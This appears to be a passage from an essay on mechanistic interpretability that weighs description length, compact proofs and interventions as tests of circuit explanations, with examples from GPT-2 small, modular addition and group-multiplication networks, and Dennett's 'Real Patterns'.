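The first term measures the explanation's complexity and the second its unfaithfulness. We can estimate both for the indirect object task from the results of Zhang and colleagues. They ran GPT-2 small on 26,000 new sentences, and it chose the wrong name in 225. A bit map of its choices takes 26,000 bits, one for each sentence. With the rule "output the name that occurs once", we need only list the 225 exceptions, which takes about 1,870 bits.

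A circuit could shorten the list by predicting some of the errors. The person receiving the description would run the circuit on every sentence. If the model's errors are commoner where the circuit predicts one, a code that treats those sentences separately needs fewer bits. We also have to say which heads are in the circuit, and at which words. These are rough totals, leaving out the few bits needed to state the rule and the error rates:

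| Description | Bits to specify the heads | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit map | 0 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Rule alone | 0 | 1,870 | 1,870 |
| Original 26-head circuit | 200 | 1,770 | 1,970 |
| Circuit with 63 additions | 650 | 1,000 | 1,650 |

Most of the compression comes from the rule. The original circuit predicts too few of the errors to save as many bits as it takes to specify, at least on this number of sentences. The 63 additions take about 450 bits to specify and save about 770, so the errors contain a pattern that passes Dennett's test. The enlarged circuit disagrees with the model on more sentences than the rule does (332 against 225). It still saves bits because the model is wrong in 38% of the cases where this circuit predicts an error, and in only 0.2% of the others.

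These totals assume that the recipient already has the network's weights, but a recipient with all the weights can run the whole network and doesn't need a list of exceptions. Without any weights, the recipient would need those of the 26 heads, about five million numbers, which would take far more space than the bit map. A circuit is therefore a short description of the network's choices only if the weights aren't counted. The interpretation compresses the behaviour, and the circuit shows which parts of the network carry information about the exceptions.

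Gauderis and colleagues avoid part of this problem by not adding the two terms. Since researchers know the network exactly, they can fix how much error they will accept and look for the simplest explanation within that limit. Both simplicity and the acceptable error then depend on the person who has to understand the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part does, because otherwise "a mathematical function" would be a perfectly accurate description of every component.

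A short description may explain nothing. For example, a zip file of GPT-2 small's answers would be much smaller than the answers and would restore them exactly, so the answers must contain a pattern. But the file wouldn't help anyone work out the answer to a new sentence or the effect of removing a head. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding something means compressing information about it in a mentally useful form, so that we can generate what we need to know. Hardly anyone can use a zip file that way without first unpacking it, which only gives back the original answers.

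### Compressing the activations

Researchers have applied description length more often to activations than to behaviour. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied it to sparse autoencoders. For GPT-2 small, they considered one with 25,000 features, 65 of them active on each token. Each active feature takes about 14.6 bits to identify and 7 more to give its strength, so a token takes about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376.

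As they acknowledge, this comparison is a little unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93% of the variance. But the unfairness is large. If the raw activations may also lose 7%, the standard formula for compressing normally distributed numbers gives about 1.9 bits per activation, or about 1,470 in total. The saving then shrinks from 74% to about 5%, so most of the apparent compression comes from not counting the autoencoder's residual error. A good code for the raw activations might need even fewer bits, because the formula treats them as unrelated to one another, which they aren't.

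Description length is still a better guide than sparsity for choosing among autoencoders. If researchers reward only sparsity, the ideal autoencoder has a separate feature for every example, which amounts to memorising the data. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Features in sparser autoencoders looked like whole digits, and those in denser ones looked like small fragments. Ayonrinde and colleagues also wanted people to be able to understand each feature separately, which compression alone doesn't guarantee.

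*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) includes the residual error in the total. It adds up the bits needed to specify which features are active, their values, and a correction that brings the remaining error within a set tolerance, plus the bits for the feature dictionary, spread across the data. The paper uses this total to compare ordinary features, each a single direction, with blocks of several directions that switch on together. Reconstruction always improved as the blocks got bigger, so it could not be used to choose the best size. For DINOv3, an image model, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions.

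Blocks save bits mainly because one label covers several directions. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has four directions, choosing the same 40 directions individually out of 4,000 takes about 319 bits. Using blocks also changed what the researchers found. In an older image model, different neurons respond to curves at different angles, and an autoencoder splits the angles among even more features. A single block covered every angle, which suggests that the many separate curve detectors are parts of one representation.

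How much error is tolerable depends on the task. When Fel and colleagues degraded DINOv3's activations, the model could still classify images almost as well with 80% of the variance intact, but it needed about 90% to estimate depth reliably. A description that explains most of the variance may also omit a variable the algorithm uses. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a small network represented an easy feature of its input and a hard one. With only the two strongest components of its activity, it identified the easy feature perfectly, but it was at chance on the hard one until at least four components were restored.

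### From a pattern to the process behind it

Dennett shows that two different processes can produce nearly the same bar code. The program behind his first six images printed sharp-edged squares and added noise. For a second set, he started with black dots that clustered around five centres and thinned out between them. He then repeatedly picked a random vertical line of three dots and gave all three the majority colour. The edges of the bands gradually sharpened, although no step specified a square.

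Dennett uses these images in an argument with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor thought that the patterns in people's behaviour come from an orderly process in the brain, partly hidden by interference, much as noise partly hides the first program's squares. Dennett replied that many small processes could combine to produce approximately the same order without any of them containing it. Realists about the indirect object circuit take Fodor's position if they say that the three steps run in the network while other heads interfere. The pattern in the outputs would be just as real if Dennett's kind of explanation were right.

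The exceptions can help to tell the processes apart. The first program puts edges almost exactly at the 10th, 20th and 30th dots, whereas the second more often puts them one dot to either side. Dennett says we may reasonably ignore such differences and keep the simpler description. That is sensible for predicting the image, but to find out which program made it, we should look closely at the edges. For the same reason, a network's errors are particularly good evidence about its algorithm, since two algorithms that agree on ordinary cases may make different errors elsewhere.

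Dennett would object to a sharp division between patterns and causes. He argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern has also found a causal power, and gives the example of a restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch". The sign would attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would matter more than changing the colour of its letters, so the meaning affects the crowd. Similarly, changing which name is repeated changes GPT-2 small's answer, so repetition affects the output. But neither example shows the steps between cause and effect.

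*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers, like neuroscientists, need a more rigorous way to get from observations to mechanisms. For the three-step algorithm, researchers would first need to find activity that represents which name is repeated, using a short interpretation chosen before the test. Changing that activity should then change the later steps and the answer as the algorithm predicts, through pathways the network normally uses. Wang and colleagues got some of this evidence by reversing the S-Inhibition Heads' signals, although those signals mostly mark a place in the sentence rather than a name.

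### Predictions on unfamiliar inputs

A description that compresses familiar data well may fail on new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small transformers trained to match brackets, as in "( [ ] )". They simplified the queries and keys that determine which tokens an attention head attends to. When they kept only four dimensions of the queries and keys, the simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, it often gave different answers, although the original was still almost perfect.

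The simplified network had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth of nesting, but lost finer distinctions that mattered for new arrangements. When Friedman and colleagues instead forced a head to attend to only one bracket at a time, the network did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets. Anyone who relied on that version would have overestimated how well the original generalises.

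The researchers found similar gaps in networks trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy words from earlier in the code, reduced agreement with the original to 75% on repeated words in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time instead of testing a complete circuit. But the experiments show that agreement on familiar data isn't enough to make a pattern projectible.

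More recent results are encouraging for patterns that researchers identify by intervening on the network. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of five tasks. In one task, indirect object identification, the key variable is whether the right name comes first or second. They located the activity that represents this variable and copied it from a new sentence into several familiar ones that the model had answered correctly. If the model's answers to the familiar sentences then changed as the algorithm implies, they predicted that it would answer the new sentence correctly.

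Each method predicts which of the model's answers are correct. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Changing the language of the names lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%. The model's confidence in its answers scored at most 0.767, while the intervention method scored 0.997. Across all five tasks, the intervention method was the best of those tested on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar input.

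This is good evidence that the variable is a projectible pattern. It also gives researchers a way to judge when to rely on the algorithm, much as a pressure gauge helps physicists judge when to trust the ideal gas law. They can check whether the network has computed the variable in its usual way without already knowing the right answer, but they have to run the network on the new sentence to do so. The method predicts whether an answer is right, but not which mistake the network will make or why.

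Activity that had stronger effects when the researchers swapped it was generally better at predicting whether an answer was right. But some activity in early layers had strong effects and predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes those early variables easily even when it goes on to make a mistake. The method also had less of an advantage where the researchers knew less about the mechanism. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra, their algorithm described little more than how the model selects an option. On familiar versions of those questions, the method scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 they got from the model's confidence alone.

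## Compression tests on small arithmetic networks

Researchers have got much further with small networks trained on arithmetic than with GPT-2 small, where nobody has derived the three steps for finding "Mary" from the weights. They have written the arithmetic networks' algorithms as formulas and checked them against the weights and on every possible input. If an approximate account can state any network's true algorithm, it should be able to do so for these networks.

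### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and larger totals wrap round, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Their main network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the others. Much later in training, it learned to add the others almost perfectly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

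The network places each number on a circle and stores the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which the network does with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

A clock face, which has 12 numbers instead of 113, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. The cosine and sine are −0.866 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.866 for 8. The identities then give

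cos(7 + 8) = (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

sin(7 + 8) = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock, the correct time 15 hours past twelve. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c as cos(a + b − c), which it can compute from the same quantities. Here 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

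With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, which is hardly a lead at all. The network therefore uses several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, moving from one number to the next takes you k/113 of the way round. The main network used frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and added up the scores:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The αₖ are fixed weights, one for each frequency. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps go almost exactly once round the circle. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five weights are 1, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores about 1.4.

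### Whether the rest is noise

This formula, with five fitted weights, explains 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million logits (113 candidates for each of 12,769 pairs). Because length scales with the square root of variance, the unexplained part is still about 22% as long as the logits themselves. The fit is looser inside the network, where a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons.

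Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network with what they should contain if the network used the algorithm. Before the replacements, the loss on pairs the network had not trained on was about 0.00000024.

| Change to the network | Effect on loss |
|---|---|
| Replace the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 3% higher |
| Keep only the cosines and sines of a + b in the neurons | 77% lower |
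| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 70% lower |
| Replace the logits with the fitted formula | 80% lower |

When the researchers instead removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Four other networks with the same design used three or four frequencies each, and their losses fell by 70% to 74% when the researchers removed everything except those frequencies.

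A loss this small also means that the main network made no mistakes on the new pairs. If it had chosen a wrong answer, the right one would have had a probability of at most one half, giving a loss of at least 0.69 on that pair. One such mistake among roughly 8,900 pairs would have made the average loss about 300 times higher. The fitted formula's loss is lower still, so it makes no mistakes either. The algorithm therefore needs no list of exceptions here. What it omits affects only the margin by which the right answer outscores the others, whereas in GPT-2 small the omitted heads changed some of the answers.

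The loss fell, as we would expect if the rest were noise. When the right answer leads by many logits, the loss is roughly proportional to e^(−lead). Suppose random disturbances raise the lead by one logit half the time and lower it by one logit the other half. The average lead is unchanged, but the average loss is 54% higher, because the average of e and 1/e is 1.54. Removing random disturbances should therefore lower the loss, while removing a step the network needed should raise it.

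But a lower loss doesn't prove that the rest has no pattern. A circuit that omits GPT-2 small's Negative Name Mover Heads can also beat the full network, although those heads follow a pattern. Similarly, partway through the addition network's training, keeping only the key frequencies already improved its performance on new pairs. Much of the rest was then a second mechanism rather than noise, consisting of memorised answers that worked well on the training pairs and were useless on the others. Nanda and colleagues found that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, later removed most of this memorisation. This makes the case for calling the final remainder noise stronger than the ablations alone do, because we also know where much of the remainder came from and that training was removing it.

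### A small part with a job to do

Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how its neurons multiply cosines and sines. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked this out for a simpler network that adds modulo 59 and always attends equally to both numbers. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues had found in 2023 that such networks use a different method, which they named the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm above.

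A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying. On the clock face, the point halfway between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 7.5. Doubling that angle gives 15, or 3 o'clock. The neurons do the doubling by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(θ + φ)] cos(c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − c)

Here θ is the halfway angle, c is the candidate's angle, φ runs once around the circle, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron covers one value of φ and contributes the area of a thin rectangle under the curve. The sum over the network's neurons is within 3% to 5% of the integral.

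This method gives only a faint signal for numbers that are nearly opposite on a clock, and none for exact opposites such as 12 and 6, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. Yet the clock formula, which doesn't include this weakness, explained 98% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 86% for the pizza formula, which does.

Yip and colleagues found the reason in a part of the neurons' activity that looks negligible. For most neurons, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the input. The largest of the remaining components usually has twice that frequency, and it adds roughly the following to a candidate's score:

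−(π/2) cos(a − b) cos(a + b − c)

When a and b are opposite, cos(a − b) is −1, so this term favours the right answer most strongly where the main signal fails. The researchers trained 150 more networks and found the doubled frequency in about 84% of the neurons. Dismissing the last 4% as noise would have meant missing a working part of the algorithm, so the size of a remainder is poor evidence of whether it belongs to the mechanism.

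### From an interpretation to a proof

Ablation tests usually report averages. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test, using the interpretation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this requires no understanding and is impossible for most real tasks. A compact proof needs much less computation because it relies on the interpretation to cover many inputs at once.

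An interpretation is never exact, so the proof must allow for whatever the interpretation omits. Gross and colleagues assume the unexplained parts take the values that do the most harm, a method they call pessimal ablation. Suppose the interpreted part puts the right answer 3 logits ahead. If the unexplained parts can reduce that lead by at most 2, the network must be right. If they could reduce it by 4, Gross and colleagues count the input as a failure, even though the network may well get it right.

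They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and copies whatever it attends to. This was enough to construct proofs of very different lengths:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations (approximate) |
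|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input. It works because attention takes a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Shorter proofs require more understanding of the network but guarantee less, because they replace more of it with the simplified account. There was also some evidence that faithfulness affects the guarantee separately from length. Several types of proof treat attention as depending only on a number's size, and their guarantees tended to be higher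 for networks in which this was closer to the truth.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares ways of judging interpretations, values compact proofs because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. Description length does this too, but it measures simplicity in bits rather than computing time. The results of compact proofs also depend on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For example, the last two rows of the table concern the same networks and differ mainly in how they bound sums. When two parts of a sum depend on the same number, the cruder method uses the worst value of that number for each part separately, even though the number can't have two values at once. Avoiding this doubled the guarantee.

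Small errors with no known structure are a harder problem. If 100 errors of 0.1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several of the matrices that determine attention. The actual error in the product was small, but the worst case was orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens.

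An accurate interpretation can still produce a loose bound. If a remainder is noise with no pattern, ignoring it is reasonable when describing the algorithm, but that same remainder makes a short proof difficult. The numerical integration account has this problem too. Its actual error is 3% to 5%, but the best bound that Yip and colleagues could prove quickly was between 48% and 70%.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

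Modular addition forms a group, which is, roughly, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them that can always be undone. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, called S₅, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Two teams analysed networks of the same design trained to combine rearrangements in S₅, and each described a different algorithm.

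Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. According to this account, the network does the following:

1. Convert the two inputs, a and b, into matrices.
2. Multiply the matrices to get the matrix for ab.
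3. For each candidate c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c is ab.

In the clock algorithm, the matrices are rotations. The main S₅ network used one set of 4 × 4 matrices and one set of single numbers, +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. Scores based on these two sets explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When Chughtai and colleagues used only those scores, the loss fell by 70%, much as it had for modular addition.

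Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up and concluded that the network rules out possibilities. One of their example neurons tests whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The rearrangement that happens first moves that object to some intermediate place, and the other rearrangement moves the object from one particular place to place 1. The neuron assigns a number to each:

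| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first rearrangement moves the object here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the other moves the object here to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only if the places match, which means the object ends up in place 1. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, which rules out place 1. Another neuron with the signs reversed handles negative sums. There are 25 questions of the form "does the object in place i end up in place j?", and their answers together identify the combined rearrangement. The rearrangements that give the same answer to such a question form a coset, so Stander and colleagues called these coset circuits.

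### What the bounds settled

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the dispute with compact proofs. They argued that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, called a ρ-set, much as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. Each neuron handles a pair of these vectors, and the network's scores come from summing over the pairs.

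Their proof uses this account to build an idealized network that follows it exactly. Because of symmetry, running this network once shows how far the right answer's logit leads the others on every input. The proof then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized one's. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also be right. The idealized network fits Norton's definition of an idealization, with the advantage that the proof limits its distance from the real network on every input.

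Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of them, so the average guarantee was 50.4%. The coset-based proof guaranteed 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues also could not get a useful bound from Chughtai and colleagues' account, because it leaves the multiplication step as a black box.

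These results don't show that the coset account is false. Every network that Wu and colleagues examined had the neuron properties that both earlier teams described, including the networks for which the coset proof guaranteed nothing. A neuron fits the ρ-set account exactly when it has both properties. The earlier accounts are therefore partly true but incomplete, at least about single neurons, and the bounds rank the three accounts by how much each specifies. Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an interpretation but a useless bound as only weak evidence against it, because their translation of the coset account into a proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

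A tight bound isn't proof of the algorithm either, because the theorem is about accuracy. But it is much better evidence than matching outputs would be, since the idealized network has the same parts as the real one and the proof compares the two through their weights. The ρ-set account also explains a fact it wasn't designed to explain, which is evidence, independent of the bound, that it describes how the networks work. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learned one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the common one and 10 for the rare one. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

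Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a good bound and found that many departed from the ρ-set account. In some, a vector differed between pairs of vectors when it should have been the same for all of them, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. Others lacked neurons for some of the pairs. Among the 55% of networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

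More familiar tests had not exposed these gaps. Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the account could not describe, and the results still seemed to support it. The 70% fall in loss that Chughtai and colleagues reported also left completeness untested. It suggested that what they had removed was unnecessary, but not that they had fully explained what they kept.

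### A common algorithm for modular addition

By 2025, researchers had described several ways for a network to add, including the clock and pizza algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. With this theorem, we can identify a number from its remainders when the divisors share no factors. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

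A prime such as 113 has no smaller divisors except 1, so the networks can only do something similar. At frequency 14, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 105 sit close together on the circle, and a neuron that fires for one tends to fire for the others. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different group, and the answer is the number in all the groups.

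Their account makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. They model the scores as a sum of m cosines with random frequencies, and prove that the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead worth 10% of the maximum score, four frequencies are enough when n is 113, and eight are enough when n is 11,300. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues could also replace the neurons in networks of up to four layers with simple waves, usually without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

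This is good evidence for a shared pattern, but "the same algorithm" is true here only at a high level of abstraction. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with either a list or a queue. The clock network multiplies and the pizza network averages, and the common account is true of both because it leaves that difference out. An account that specifies less has fewer ways to be wrong. It also can't predict the pizza network's trouble with opposite numbers, for which we need the more detailed algorithm. (Whether one network can have several equally good algorithms is a further question.)

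McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, not just for modular addition. They base this on the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found, which they take to show that the matrix account is not universal. That conclusion is too strong if Wu and colleagues are right that the networks have both properties. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested nothing between modular addition, which has very little group structure, and rearrangements, which have a great deal. They also don't know why adding a layer, or letting the network learn how to represent its inputs, makes it use only a few frequencies instead of about n/2.

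### How far the methods reach

These networks are tiny, and their tasks have exact mathematical definitions. Modular addition has 12,769 possible inputs, S₅ has 14,400 and the largest-of-four task has about 17 million, so researchers can check their proofs by running the network on every input. A compact proof also needs a formal definition of good performance, which is hard to give for most uses of language.

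Another obstacle is writing the proofs, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models because researchers wrote the earlier proofs by hand. The paper proposes deriving proofs from a crosscoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but shares features across layers. This could remove much of the manual work, but researchers would still need to bound the crosscoder's reconstruction errors, and worst-case errors could build up across layers, as they did within the one-layer networks.

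Gauderis and colleagues suggest avoiding some of that error through compressive refinement, which restructures a network into simpler parts without changing the function it computes. This leaves no discrepancy to bound, but the difficulty is then finding a restructured network that is simple enough to understand. For a language model such as GPT-2 small, nobody has yet produced a short exact restructuring or a compact proof that covers a behaviour like finding "Mary".

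## Rival algorithms for the same network

If an algorithm only has to fit a network approximately, two different algorithms may fit it about equally well. Dennett discussed this possibility for patterns in general, using the example of two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy bar code. Jones uses the simple rule for the squares and accepts a high error rate. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated rule and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time. Brown thinks this shows that Jones's pattern is an illusion. Jones replies that he would be broke if it were, and that his easy predictions let him place more good bets than Brown can.

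Jones and Brown don't really contradict each other, because Brown has only added detail to Jones's rule, much as Zhang and colleagues added heads to the indirect object circuit. In Dennett's harder case, the two men interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman named Ella. Their interpretations mostly agree but sometimes lead to opposite predictions about whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will take her own life. Each man is right in some of these cases and attributes his errors to noise. If there is no pattern in who is right, neither can use his errors to improve his theory. Dennett concluded that both patterns would be equally real and that "nothing deeper would settle the issue".

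Dennett agrees that anyone who examined Ella closely enough just before she acted could tell which man was right. But he argues that this evidence belongs to a more detailed level of description, which both men had chosen to ignore when they accepted that they would sometimes be wrong. He doesn't think all interpretations are equally good. An interpretation fails if its defender has to keep inventing strange beliefs to save it.

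The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett rejected the comparison because the rival interpretations he had in mind make different predictions, which the two scales never do.

### How allowing error creates ties

Two algorithms that reproduce all of a network's outputs can differ only in their steps, but two that approximate the network can also differ in their outputs. Suppose a network chooses between two names in 1,000 sentences, and two algorithms each get 100 of its choices wrong. If they are both wrong on 20 sentences, they give different answers on 160, and each matches the network on 80 of those.

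Even then, it helps to know both algorithms. They are right on about 820 of the 840 sentences where they agree, or almost 98%, but each is right on only half of the 160 where they disagree. Using both can also shorten the description. Listing the errors of one algorithm takes about 470 bits. With both, recording which is right in each disagreement takes 160 bits, and listing the errors they share takes about 140 more. The shortest description therefore uses both if the second algorithm can be stated in fewer than about 170 bits. A tie of this kind is some evidence that neither algorithm is a complete account of the network.

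More data will decide between the algorithms if one matches the network's behavior more often, or if researchers find a rule for when each one matches it better. Researchers can also intervene on the network. A claim that a network runs an algorithm is about steps inside the network, so it needs evidence from inside. For Dennett, by contrast, attributing a belief to Ella says nothing specific about the parts of her brain, so evidence from inside her head seems irrelevant.

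Dennett also mentions a case closer to circuits. Two people agree about everything a device will do, but they describe it as different Turing machines (simple idealized computers) and disagree about which of its actions are errors. He thinks there is no answer to which machine it really is. Researchers have tested whether interventions favour one description of a neural network over another, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

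### Searching every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute logic functions. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they looked for explanations of it in two ways.

First, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by choosing a threshold above which its activity counts as 1 and below which it counts as 0. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 each.

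Second, they started with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates, and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They tested the candidates with interchange interventions. Both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, fitting the network in a total of 159 different ways.

All these circuits reproduced the network's answers without error, so the rivals don't come from residual error. Allowing some error could only add more rivals, because any explanation that fits exactly also fits approximately.

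When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm in the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. These counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

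Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, at least for up to four functions. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But size alone doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

### How many of the rivals conflict

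Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same method but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, incompatible explanations may differ only slightly. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and most of the differences among them are minor.

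Many come from neurons whose activity has more than two levels. One neuron in the first layer is most active when neither input is on and least active when both are:

| Inputs that are on | Neuron's activity | Threshold at 0.321 | Threshold at −0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| One | between the thresholds | 0 | 1 |
| Both | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron detects that neither input is on if we use the higher threshold, and that at most one is on if we use the lower. Both descriptions are true, but a better one is that the neuron's activity falls as more inputs come on. The first two descriptions conflict only if we add that later neurons use one distinction and ignore the other.

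Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. One neuron in the second layer receives signals from two neurons, which we can read as "not both on" and "neither on". In one interpretation it computes OR, and in another it copies the first signal. These gates give different results only when the first signal is 0 and the second is 1. No input can produce that combination, because both inputs would have to be on and off at once. But an interchange intervention can, by taking the first neuron's activity from a run with both inputs on and the second's from a run with neither on. The second-layer neuron's output would then show whether it behaves like OR or like a copy.

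Grouping the 24 interpretations by the thresholds they use gives six groups of four. Within each group, the interpretations differ only on combinations that no input can produce.

The researchers also used interventions to test 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four passed. One amounts to "at least one input is on, and they are not both on", and another to "it is false that both are on or neither is". These two formulas use the same neurons, and each becomes the other if we swap the labels 0 and 1 for the intermediate steps, so Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fits them well. The other two add a redundant check, so all four describe essentially one method. There is still a real disagreement about location, because either of two neurons could carry the information that at least one input is on.

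This example covers only one circuit and one small network, so we can't tell how far the larger totals would shrink if someone sorted them the same way. But tens of thousands of interpretations could describe fewer competing algorithms.

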